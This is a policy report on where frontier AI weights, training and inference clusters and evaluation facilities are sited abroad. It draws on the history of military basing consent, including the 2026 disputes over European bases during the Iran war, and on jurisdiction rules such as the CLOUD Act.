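# Siting frontier model weights, evaluation facilities and data centres in foreign host states

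## What is being located, and what location does and does not decide

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them over the internet. Each model depends on a file of learned numbers called weights, on large data centres full of chips, and on secure facilities where people test what the model can do, all of which have to be located somewhere. Most of the chips are in the United States, but some are already elsewhere, and governments in Europe and the Gulf are competing for more.

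The host state is the state where a facility stands, and the home state is the one whose government or companies own, supply or run it. Governments know this relationship from military bases, embassies and, more recently, data embassies, which are data centres abroad that the host agrees to treat much as it would an embassy. At a frontier AI facility, unusually, the most valuable thing in the building may be a file that fits on a portable drive.

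### Four assets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The file is small for its value. One trillion weights take up about one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each, and a line that carries ten gigabits per second moves a terabyte in about thirteen minutes. Storing weights therefore requires very little from a site beyond a disk and good security, and no developer has to go abroad to find room for them. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that when developers publish weights on purpose, third parties can download, run and adapt the model without depending on a central provider. Someone with a stolen copy and enough chips is in roughly that position, and no agreement with a host state will bring the copy back.

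A training cluster is many thousands of chips that work on one model for weeks or months, constantly exchanging intermediate results. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), it needs electricity, often gigawatts of it, as well as high-capacity grid connections, specialised equipment and skilled construction labour. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, using more than 200 megawatts.

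Nobody moves a large cluster in a crisis, and replacing one is slow. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on the whole data-centre buildout, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to add. Almost all of the computing power behind notable models comes through a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An owner who loses a large cluster therefore has to wait for new chips alongside other buyers. A standalone data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100, by contrast, is portable enough to smuggle, according to Brookings.

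An inference cluster runs the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. It can use the same chips as a training cluster, but a company can spread inference over many smaller sites. Each site needs good network links to its users and a working copy of the weights, because chips must hold a model in memory to run it. A company that trains only at home can therefore still end up with its weights in a dozen countries by serving customers there.

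An evaluation facility is a secured site or computing environment where testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Testing requires running a model, which uses modest power compared with training. The site must have isolation from outside networks, vetted staff, and legal permission to handle the sensitive material that some tests involve. In a black-box test, the testers send questions and read the answers, so the weights can stay in another country. In a white-box test, they examine the weights and the model's internal workings, so they must either have the weights brought to the facility or travel to where the weights are held.

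### Five facts about one building

People often say that a country "has" a certain amount of AI compute (the computing capacity of AI chips). This conflates five separate facts: where a facility is, who owns it, who operates it, whose laws apply to it, and who can in practice switch it off.

In a hypothetical example, a Norwegian pension fund owns the building and chips of a data centre outside Porto, Portugal. An Indian company operates the site, and its staff control physical access and monitor the systems. Portuguese law applies, but so does American law, because the chips came with an American export licence (government permission to send controlled goods to a foreign user) that limits who may use them. The electricity comes mainly over one line from Spain, so a Spanish grid company could shut down the whole site once the backup generators run out of fuel.

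These five parties are in five countries, and each has a different kind of power. The Portuguese police can enter the site, and the Norwegians can sell. The Indian company decides which job runs at a given time. The US government can withdraw the licence and punish anyone who ignores the withdrawal, but it cannot switch the machines off itself. The Spanish company can switch them off but has no other power.

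Real cases are usually less scattered, since one large American company will often own and operate its own site, but the distinctions matter even then. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain, separating where a firm has its headquarters from where production happens. They count nine positions for Swiss-headquartered companies and one for operations on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through operations on its territory. They add that neither a firm's headquarters nor its production site establishes government control by itself.

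The user of a data centre may be yet another party. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run partly on machines that belong to cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack operational control of these machines and could not, for example, move the chips over to its own research. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely, so their location does not necessarily determine who uses them. In November 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published its own estimate, in *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, that two-fifths of China's AI compute came through the "cloud loophole", under which Chinese firms rent chips that American export rules would not let them buy. The new American rule discussed in that article aims to close the loophole. If the estimate is even half right, the location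 of chips is a poor guide to what Chinese developers can use.

A site's location determines whose police and soldiers are nearest, which power grid and water supply it draws on, what local courts can order by default, and who can hit the building with a drone. It does not determine who profits from the site or whose models run on it.

### Why inference spreads out and training need not

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A request from Singapore to Virginia and back travels about 30,000 kilometres, so the trip alone takes at least 150 milliseconds. That delay is annoying in a spoken conversation. Serving users from nearby shortens it and, as Brookings observes, also lowers bandwidth costs. But a model that works for ten minutes on a programming task could sit on another continent without anyone noticing the delay, and the more AI work takes that form, the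 less delay should count in siting.

Local data rules give companies a reason to run inference abroad even where delay does not matter. Some states require companies to keep certain data inside their borders, and a hospital or bank under such a rule can use a foreign model only if it runs inside the country. Gomes writes that states without the chips for this can either run limited models on ordinary servers or send their data to a provider elsewhere. He cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that a cloud company rents out), and only 30 of these offered the graphics chips that AI uses. The same researchers call countries with chips suited to training "Compute North", those with chips suited only to inference "Compute South", and the rest "Compute Desert".

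No user is waiting during training, and the developer sends the data in once and takes the weights out at the end. The cluster can therefore be built wherever power and chips are available together soonest. A company can train in a distant desert, and a government can insist on training at home without slowing the service for customers anywhere.

The line between training and inference is blurry. Developers use a lot of inference in their own research, and Brookings counts this use, along with training, as especially sensitive. No one knows precisely how compute divides between training and inference. Brookings collects three views: the International Energy Agency saw a decisive shift of AI energy use towards inference, McKinsey projected that inference would overtake training in energy demand from 2027, and the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI judged in August 2025 that the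 trend was unclear. A host state that agrees to "an inference site" should therefore ask whether the developer will use it for its own research.

### Where the compute stands now

The best recent count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and data centres. On 27 October 2026 it introduced an explorer of AI chip imports, which estimates national shares from customs records. Since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for every other country together. The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explained in a Taiwanese news report on the release. The same report gives the United States 78% of the compute that countries newly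 acquired in the first half of 2026, and puts China at about 18% by number of chips, well above its share of computing power, since many of its chips are weaker. (The article wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, so its finer figures deserve some caution.)

Older counts agree about the United States' share of AI compute but less well about China's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the United States around 75% of high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. In a 2025 Epoch database of known clusters, which Gomes cites, China had roughly 15%. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who used Epoch's cluster data, warned that the Chinese entries cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Customs records also miss smuggled chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into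 China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, so any figure for China's share is less certain than the American one. The locations of individual sites are also only partly known. In September 2026 the site-by-site database in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

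Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure counts compute by owner rather than by location, and it is close to the 72% on American soil only by coincidence. An Amazon cluster in Ireland counts toward the first figure but not the second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that a company with headquarters in one country may build in another.

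### Why companies look abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life. They found that time to power, meaning how soon the chips can run, matters more than either electricity prices or taxes, the usual explanations for where data centres are built. In the United States, a one-year delay costs such a site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling electricity prices costs it $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million. Delay matters more because a site earns nothing until it is finished and nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Cheap land or labour barely reduces the total cost, since most of the capital goes on chips and servers, which sell at similar prices everywhere.

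The paper calls its conclusions tentative, and much of the relevant data is proprietary. It also says that frontier training has outgrown 100 megawatts, so its calculations fit a large inference site better than the biggest training clusters. Still, the ranking of causes is plausible, and it explains why a state with quick permits and spare power, such as the United Arab Emirates, can compete with much larger economies.

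Permits for new data centres are getting harder to obtain in the United States. Brookings reports that some counties have moratoriums in force, that bipartisan bills propose statewide ones, and that residents are worried about power prices, water and land. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 in an election where many candidates campaigned against data centres.

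Capital is another attraction of Gulf states, which can offer sovereign wealth along with land and energy. According to Understanding AI, by late 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle were all spending more on capital projects than their operations brought in. It is unclear how much this matters, because in August 2026 Epoch AI looked at Anthropic's buildout and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

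Companies have good reasons to look abroad, but so far they have mostly built at home. If the 78% figure for early 2026 is right, a larger share of new compute was going to the United States than before.

Because plenty of AI infrastructure is already overseas, Brookings asks which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions, rather than whether frontier infrastructure should ever go abroad. The paper, from August 2026, opens a nine-month series and does not yet offer answers. Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds data centres around the world, funds the project, and the paper takes the US government's point of view throughout. A host government has to work out which foreign facilities to admit, what to ask for in return, and what it could do if relations soured. Both governments need separate answers for different kinds of AI infrastructure,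 because a country with plenty of electricity and a poor record against foreign spies might be a good place to serve last year's model but a terrible place to keep the next model's weights.

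## Consent: how states agree to host another state's bases

Governments have more experience hosting foreign military bases than almost any other sensitive foreign property. *U.S. Overseas Basing* (Nicastro and Tilghman, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, counts at least 128 American bases in at least 51 countries as of July 2024. It classes 68 as persistent, meaning the US military had used the site continuously for at least 15 years and had some operational control over it. The other 60 are mostly newer sites, or bases that an ally runs and American forces visit. The count relies on unclassified records, so the real total may be higher.

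Of the 68 persistent bases, 56 date from the Cold War. Most host governments therefore inherited a permission that an earlier government gave, usually with the Soviet Union in mind.

### What a basing agreement contains

A basing agreement lets one state keep military or intelligence facilities on another's territory. It can be a treaty, which in the United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without that vote. Nicastro and Tilghman note that American basing rights often rest on executive agreements. The host may have stricter rules. Since 1987 the Philippine constitution has allowed foreign bases only under a treaty that the Philippine Senate approves. Some terms may be secret. In February 2026 Carns, a junior defence minister, confirmed in a written answer to the British Parliament titled *USA* that classified agreements,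 as well as published ones, apply to parts of the American presence in Britain.

The two governments then have to settle where the foreign forces may go and what they may do there. In 1951 Denmark agreed that the United States could build and run facilities inside "defence areas" in Greenland, for the defence of Greenland and the rest of the NATO area. That wording covers almost any military equipment. A vague purpose means that nobody has to foresee every future weapon when signing, but it can lead to disputes when a new one arrives. The foreign state's control over a site also varies. According to Nicastro and Tilghman, it can include deciding who enters, owning or leasing the land, starting construction projects, and being exempt from the host's legal jurisdiction.

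Either the host state or the state using the base may pay. Djibouti agreed in 2014 to host an American base for $63 million a year, while Japan and South Korea contribute to the cost of the American forces they host. Elsewhere, payment is in aid, weapons or training, which makes the price harder to see. Running costs are additional. *The Politics of Foreign Military Bases* (Brown, 2020) cites a RAND estimate that keeping one American base open abroad costs $50 million to $200 million a year.

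Agreements also differ in how long they last. The Greenland agreement runs for as long as the North Atlantic Treaty does, whereas the 1966 agreement on Pine Gap, an intelligence station in Australia, let either side withdraw on a year's notice after the first ten years. Under the Greenland agreement, American equipment stays American property, and the United States may remove it before the agreement ends or within a reasonable time afterwards. An AI company would want the same right for its chips, though it would have to leave behind the power lines and probably the building.

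### Crimes by visiting forces

A status of forces agreement (SOFA) settles which state's law applies to visiting forces and their property. Much of the 1951 NATO agreement covers routine matters such as uniforms, vehicle markings and the carrying of arms. *US Forces in the UK* (Brooke-Holland, 2015), written for members of Parliament, explains how the agreement works together with the Visiting Forces Act 1952 in Britain. Under Article VII of the agreement, the sending and host states share criminal jurisdiction.

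If an American airman stationed in Italy deserts, he breaks American military law but no Italian law, so only the United States can try him. If he does something that only Italian law punishes, only Italy can try him. Most serious crimes break the law of both countries, and then Article VII determines which of them has the first claim. The United States has it if the offence was solely against American property or security, was solely against another member of the force or a dependant, or arose from the airman's official duties. Italy has it in all other cases, such as a fight with a local man in a bar. The state with the first claim can waive it, and must give "sympathetic consideration" to a request to do so if the other state considers the waiver particularly important. Article VII gives American military authorities no jurisdiction over Italians or residents of Italy unless those people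 belong to the American force.

Because of the exception for official duty, a host has the least judicial control over what foreign forces do as part of their job, which may well be what its citizens care about most. In February 1998 a low-flying US Marine Corps jet cut the cable of a ski lift near Cavalese, in northern Italy, and killed 20 people. Italian prosecutors wanted to try the crew, but the crew had been on duty, so the case went to the United States, where a military jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter.

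The agreement also covers the visiting armed forces' civilian employees but not, by default, the staff of a private company. An OpenAI engineer who stole files at an American base in Italy would be subject to Italian law like any other foreigner, unless the two governments had agreed otherwise.

### Presence, assets and uses

A host state can consent to three different things. Consent to presence is permission for foreign forces or facilities to be in the country. Consent to an asset is permission to bring in a particular kind of thing, such as a nuclear weapon. Consent to a use is permission to do a particular thing with whatever is there, such as bombing a third country.

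Denmark's experience at Thule, an American air base in north-west Greenland (now Pituffik Space Base), shows how badly consent to an asset can go wrong. Denmark clearly consented to an American presence in 1951, but in 1957 its government declared that it would not accept nuclear weapons on Danish soil under the circumstances of the time. That November the American ambassador asked the prime minister, H. C. Hansen, whether he would want to know if the United States stored such weapons in Greenland. Hansen replied in an informal, secret note that the remarks called for no comment from him. The United States took this as permission and kept nuclear bombs at Thule for part of 1958 and nuclear-armed air-defence missiles there from about 1959 to 1965.

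In January 1968 an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The Danish government assured the public that its ban on nuclear weapons covered Greenland, and Prime Minister H.C. Hansen's note to the Americans on the subject did not become public until 1995. The Americans had a legal argument, since the 1951 agreement let them store supplies and Hansen had not objected when given the chance. But his silence was a poor form of consent, because neither parliament nor the Greenlanders had any opportunity to refuse.

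Australia has tried to avoid this problem at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, where it and the United States jointly run a ground station for American intelligence satellites. Australians work throughout the station and hold senior posts. The official policy is that everything there happens with Australia's "full knowledge and concurrence". Defence minister Stephen Smith told parliament in 2013 that full knowledge meant a detailed understanding of any capability or activity on Australian territory. He said concurrence meant approval for a capability or function to be there, but not approval of every activity or task.

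Australia therefore claims informed consent to assets but only general consent to their uses. This is a much better position than Denmark's, but knowing about the station does not give Australia a veto over each use. Desmond Ball, the Australian scholar who knew most about the station from the outside, had long defended it because its satellites helped to verify arms-control agreements. He later said he could no longer defend it because of one of its uses, its role in American drone strikes.

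NATO's nuclear sharing gives the host a partial veto. The United States stores nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands for the host countries' own aircraft to carry in a war. American troops hold the bombs, and only the American president can release them. The host's pilots would fly under their own government's orders, so neither side can carry out that mission alone. However, the United States is free to remove its bombs, and if the host withheld its pilots, that would not physically stop an American crew from flying with the bombs instead.

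### The British "joint decision"

Britain and the United States have had an understanding about the use of American bases in Britain since the early Cold War. In January 1952 Winston Churchill and President Truman announced that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", to be made in light of the circumstances at the time. Their communiqué, which the U.S. Department of State later published among its historical papers, does not specify what happens if the two governments disagree, although the wording suggests that Britain has a veto.

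Members of Parliament soon asked how far the understanding extended. According to Hansard (1952), the official record of debates, one member asked Churchill whether it also applied to British air bases elsewhere. Churchill replied that it applied to bases in the United Kingdom, and he repeated this answer when the member pointed out that people in Cyprus might also care about an atomic war. In Hansard (1957), Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, was asked about American bombers on fifteen-minute alert and said that the understanding did not concern the readiness of the forces. In Hansard (1960), he confirmed that joint decision was not limited to nuclear weapons.

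An American commander could therefore put bombers based in Britain on alert without a joint decision, but needed one to send them to war, whatever bombs they carried. The understanding has lasted more than seventy years, though its present legal basis is hard to identify. When a member asked in February 2026 what legislation required a joint decision before the Americans used force from Britain, Carns replied only that ministers consider permissions case by case, which includes talking to the Americans about the nature and purpose of what they plan. Weeks later the government had to make such a decision.

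### European bases and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A European state that let American bombers take off for Iran risked legal responsibility as well as Iranian retaliation. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state that lets another use its territory for an act of aggression commits aggression itself. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* argued that the right of self-defence did not cover the strikes because no Iranian armed attack had preceded them. If so, a host's consent to the use of its territory for the first strikes would also have been unlawful.

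Spain refused outright to let the United States use bases on its territory for attacks on Iran. American forces had long used two bases in southern Spain, Rota and Morón, which the countries operate jointly under Spanish sovereignty. ARY News' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, said that fifteen American aircraft had left the two bases after the attack began. According to Segre's *El govern espanyol nega a Estats Units el permís*, offensive use needs the Spanish government's express authorisation, and the defence minister, Margarita Robles, said the agreement with Washington could operate only within international law. Spain then closed its airspace to American planes involved in the attacks, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 30 March.

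Yet Spain maintained its consent to presence. It went on hosting the bases and, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, continued to allow logistical support for the 80,000 American troops in Europe. *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reported in August that the United States was investing in room for more bombers at Morón, which it had not been able to use for bombing Iran five months earlier. This suggests that the Pentagon thinks a base is worth having even when the host may restrict its use.

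Britain first refused to let the United States use its bases, then agreed to a limited use. On 1 March Starmer (2026), in *PM statement on Iran*, accepted an American request to use them for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", which meant destroying Iranian missiles in their depots or launchers before Iran could fire them at countries in the region. He ruled out joining the strikes. Later that month, according to Arise News, Downing Street confirmed that the permission included strikes on missile sites that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

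Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that anyone could keep defensive missions separate from the wider war. The same bomber can hit a launcher one day and an unrelated target the next, and the host needs to know which target each mission will hit. In May a member asked whether the defence secretary reviewed information about individual targets before approving American missions. Carns repeated the March terms and added that the government considers the legal basis and policy rationale for any proposed activity, but did not say whether anyone in London had looked at a target list. The issue remained relevant because fighting had resumed by late August after a conditional ceasefire, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

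Other hosts set limits by purpose. Geopolitical Monitor reported that Portugal allowed the use of Lajes, its base in the Azores, only for "defensive or retaliatory" operations against military targets. France let American aircraft use French bases in the Middle East to protect the Gulf states, although President Macron said the campaign broke international law. Greece allowed operations from Souda Bay in Crete.

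In Italy the dispute was about procedure. On 27 March the government refused to let some American bombers land at Sigonella in Sicily on their way to the Middle East. Washington had not asked for authorisation beforehand, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Sources* (2026). A defence ministry source told AFP that American aircraft may use some Italian bases for logistics, but that combat missions need approval from the government, which must go to parliament for it. The source said these planes were already in the air when the request came (ARY News, *Italy denied use of base to some US aircraft headed to Mideast*, 2026).

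However, logistics can include much of what a war requires. *Italy Tells Iran It Didn't Support US War* (DeCamp, 2026), published by an anti-war website, describes a dispute in June after NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, claimed that 500 American military aircraft had taken off from bases in Italy during the campaign. The foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, insisted that Italy had never authorised the use of its bases for war actions against Iran. Both could be right if most of those flights carried fuel and cargo. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, counted about 35 American tanker aircraft in Spain, Italy, Greece and Bulgaria and another 50 or so in the Azores, Britain and Germany. If a bomber flying from Missouri refuels from a tanker based in Europe, it has in some sense used a European base, but the host can still deny that any attack began on its soil.

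Germany avoided the choice by saying that American use of Ramstein, the largest American air base in Europe, was lawful. According to Geopolitical Monitor, it cited a 2025 ruling by its constitutional court that Germany was not legally responsible for drone missions run through the base. The ruling was somewhat narrower than that, since the judges dismissed a complaint from Yemeni plaintiffs but accepted that Germany can sometimes have a duty to protect people abroad. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, officials said that Americans at Ramstein were directing attack drones during the war. They also listed bases in Britain, Portugal, Italy, France and Greece from which American forces were fuelling, arming or launching bombers, drones and ships.

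Such refusals have precedents. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that France and Italy denied their airspace to American planes on their way to bomb Libya in 1986, and that Turkey in 2003 refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory but allowed overflights. Most of the hosts in 2026 likewise tried to permit some uses and forbid others. Their limits worked best against bombers, which need permission to land, and worst against drone control and refuelling, where there is much more room to argue about what counts as an attack.

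### How consent ends

In 1947 the Philippines gave the United States the use of military bases for 99 years. In 1966 the two governments shortened the term to end in 1991. They later negotiated a new treaty that would have kept the American navy at Subic Bay for another ten years. President Corazon Aquino supported it, but the 1987 constitution required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and on 16 September 1991 the senators rejected it by twelve votes to eleven. The Americans had already given up Clark Air Base after a volcano buried much of it in ash that June. They left Subic Bay in November 1992, 45 years after the original agreement.

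The United States later regained some military access to the Philippines. A new agreement in 1998 again set the terms for visiting American forces, and since 2014 they have been able to rotate through sites inside Philippine bases and store equipment there. The United States no longer has a base there comparable to Subic Bay in 1990, but it has considerably more access than it had in 1993.

Britain and Mauritius dispute which of them is the host state on Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a joint British and American base. Britain governs the Chagos Archipelago, which includes the island, but Mauritius claims it. A treaty of May 2025 would recognise Mauritian sovereignty and let Britain keep running the base for 99 years, in return for an average of about £101 million a year. Britain would also have to inform Mauritius promptly of any armed attack on a third state directly from the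 base, but Mauritius could not veto the attack.

The treaty was not in force as of 27 November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026). It takes effect only once each side has notified the other that its internal procedures are complete. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) found no ratification in the British Parliament's records. The new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met his Mauritian counterpart on 4 November, and they agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. Mauritius has warned that it may otherwise go to court. The base continues to operate under a 1966 British-American agreement, which now runs to 2036.

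The United States is the main cause of the delay. According to allAfrica's *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?*, an October analysis, it withdrew its earlier support amid quarrels with Britain over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let it use the island for offensive operations against Iran. In September the British defence secretary acknowledged that the treaty could not proceed without American backing. Britain's refusal to allow one use of the base had therefore helped block an agreement on the base's presence for the next century. Spain's refusal had no such effect at Morón, so a host can't be sure whether the home state will treat permission for a particular use as separate from the agreement on presence.

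### Why hosts agree, and why they reopen the terms

Brown, an American officer who wrote his dissertation on foreign bases, describes the host's choice as a trade-off between security and legitimacy. A foreign base can bring protection, weapons, training and money. But a government is supposed to defend its own country, and one that leaves part of that defence to foreigners is easy for its opponents to criticise.

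*Base Politics* (2008), by the political scientist Alexander Cooley, is the best-known account of what happens after a state agrees to host a base. It argues that a basing agreement depends on how much the host's rulers need it for their own political survival and how credible the host's institutions are at keeping contracts. An authoritarian ruler may accept a base because the money and recognition help him personally, and may expel it when they stop helping. Uzbekistan told American forces to leave in 2005, after Washington criticised its killing of protesters. Cooley considers a transition to democracy the riskiest time, because new politicians have good reason to attack a deal that a dictator signed, and the courts and parliament are not yet strong enough to enforce it. Once a democracy is well established, the agreement has passed through its institutions and is mostly no longer a political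 issue.

The Philippines fits this very well. Ferdinand Marcos had profited from the bases, and the senators who rejected them sat in a legislature that was four years old. But Brown argues that such accounts concentrate on domestic institutions and neglect the threats a host faces. Using data on American military access worldwide from 1985 to 2015, he found that external threats did most to increase access, and that low-intensity revolutionary conflicts tended to reduce it. On this view, the bases closed in 1991 because the Cold War was over, and Americans came back in 1998 as competition between great powers returned. Andrew Yeo instead argues in *Activists, Alliances, and Anti-U.S. Base Protests* (2011) that protest movements succeed mainly when the political elite is already divided about whether the country needs the alliance.

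The Philippine case can't settle this, because democracy arrived and the Soviet threat disappeared within a few years of each other. The 2026 decisions don't settle it either, but they fit Cooley's view of established democracies better than one might expect. Spain, Italy and Britain all refused particular uses of the bases, but none asked the Americans to leave. Cooley's theory is mainly about whether a base survives, and it is less useful for predicting which uses a stable democracy will allow in a war its voters dislike.

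### A frontier cluster inside an existing base

In 2025 the US Air Force offered land at five bases in the United States for private AI data centres. Suppose an American AI company wants to build a 50-megawatt cluster on land leased from the Air Force at an American base in Europe. The company would run its newest model there for the Pentagon and, when there is spare capacity, for commercial customers. The basing agreement dates from the 1950s and permits facilities for the common defence. Does the American government need to ask the host state for consent again?

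An American lawyer could make a decent case that the United States does not need the host's further consent to build a cluster on an existing base. The host has already agreed to the American presence, military bases have housed computers for seventy years, and the agreement may give the United States the right to start construction. The argument would be fairly strong if soldiers ran the cluster and it did only military work. Commercial customers weaken it a great deal, because selling chatbot subscriptions has little to do with the common defence. The status of forces agreement (SOFA) would also not cover the company's engineers unless the host agreed to include them. A cluster of this size would probably need a new connection to the local grid, so the host would find out anyway.

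Denmark's consent to the US presence at Thule arguably covered nuclear weapons, but the arrangement still became a scandal when the public learned of it. A frontier model is likewise a different kind of asset from the payroll and radar computers already at the base. Even if the lawyer is right that existing consent is enough, a government that wanted to keep a model there for decades would do better to get the host's express consent in a separate agreement that names the owner, the permitted work and the events that require fresh permission.

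Consent to particular uses would be much harder to arrange. Spain could refuse American bomber missions by rejecting their flight plans, but a cluster can switch from translating manuals to choosing targets without any change that the host's liaison officer at the base would notice. The host could insist on having its own technical staff inside, as Australia has at Pine Gap, and on giving them access to records of what the machines were doing. The company would have good reason to resist, since those staff would be working a few metres from its weights.

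## Jurisdiction: whose law applies inside a hosted data centre

Most foreign-owned data centres stand on ordinary commercial land and are not covered by a basing agreement or status of forces agreement (SOFA). The host state's law applies to the building and everyone in it, as it would for any other foreign-owned business, but other laws usually apply too.

### Two claims on one server

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction (the authority to make and enforce rules). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two that matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over conduct on its territory or with substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

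Suppose Microsoft runs a server in Dublin. Ireland has a territorial claim to regulate what happens on it, and the United States has a claim based on nationality because Microsoft is an American company. If Irish law forbids Microsoft to hand over a file and American law requires it, both states may be within their rights, and Microsoft has to break one of the two laws.

The two claims are not equally easy to enforce. A state may make rules for its companies abroad, but it may not send police into another country without that country's consent. Ireland can send officers to seize the server, while the United States has to put pressure on people and property within its reach, such as executives in Seattle. Richardson and colleagues note that whether a legal claim leads to actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. *AI Infrastructure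 Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) calls such practical control operational sovereignty. A state can lack it even when its jurisdiction over a cluster is undisputed, for example if it has nobody who knows how to log in.

### The CLOUD Act

The best-known law based on a company's control of data abroad is the American CLOUD Act, which came out of a dispute over one email account. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails that it stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. The Act requires companies that provide communication, storage or remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether they store it inside or outside the United States.

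The investigators still need a warrant to read the contents. They get no right to enter a building in Ireland, but they don't need to enter it because a Microsoft employee in America can retrieve the file. The Act lets a provider challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia do. In other conflicts, the provider has to rely on American courts being generally willing to take foreign law into account.

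The Act fits a foreign AI developer that rents machines from an American cloud company better than it fits an American developer. If a Saudi developer stored its weights with Amazon in Riyadh, American investigators with a warrant could probably make Amazon hand them over. Investigators could use an ordinary subpoena for an American developer's own files. In both cases, the location of the disk would make little difference to the American claim. China also requires its companies by law to give the government access to data they hold abroad, according to Richardson and colleagues.

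### How many foreign data centres have American operators

The reach of the American claim depends on how many foreign sites American companies run. To find out, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in existing and planned investment. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries and found some in 123. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the underlying articles and announcements by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

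| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but these account for about half of the investment because they tend to be the larger ones. The paper puts the foreign-operated share of total investment at about 53%, but this seems to count Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without them, the share is about 49%.

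To estimate the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction, the paper starts with the 54% of data centre capacity that Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, placed in the United States in 2025. It then adds 48% of the remaining 46% for data centres that American companies run abroad, giving a total of 76%. The same method gives 80% for AI projects. However, the 54% measures data centre capacity rather than AI chips. If the United States has 72% of AI compute, as Epoch AI estimates, and American companies run 56% of the 18% outside both the United States and China, the total is about 82%.

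These numbers are rough. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf projects of 2025. Investment is an imperfect stand-in for compute because construction costs vary between countries and big buyers get discounts, and many projects did not report their investment. The largest gap is the unidentified operators. American companies account for about 75% of investment with a known operator, but a well-known American cloud company is easier to identify than a small local one, so the unknown sites may be less American than the known ones. On the other hand, asking about "sovereign" projects probably turned up more government-backed sites and fewer ordinary commercial ones than a random sample would have. The data support little beyond the fairly safe conclusion that American companies run a large share of the most expensive sites abroad.

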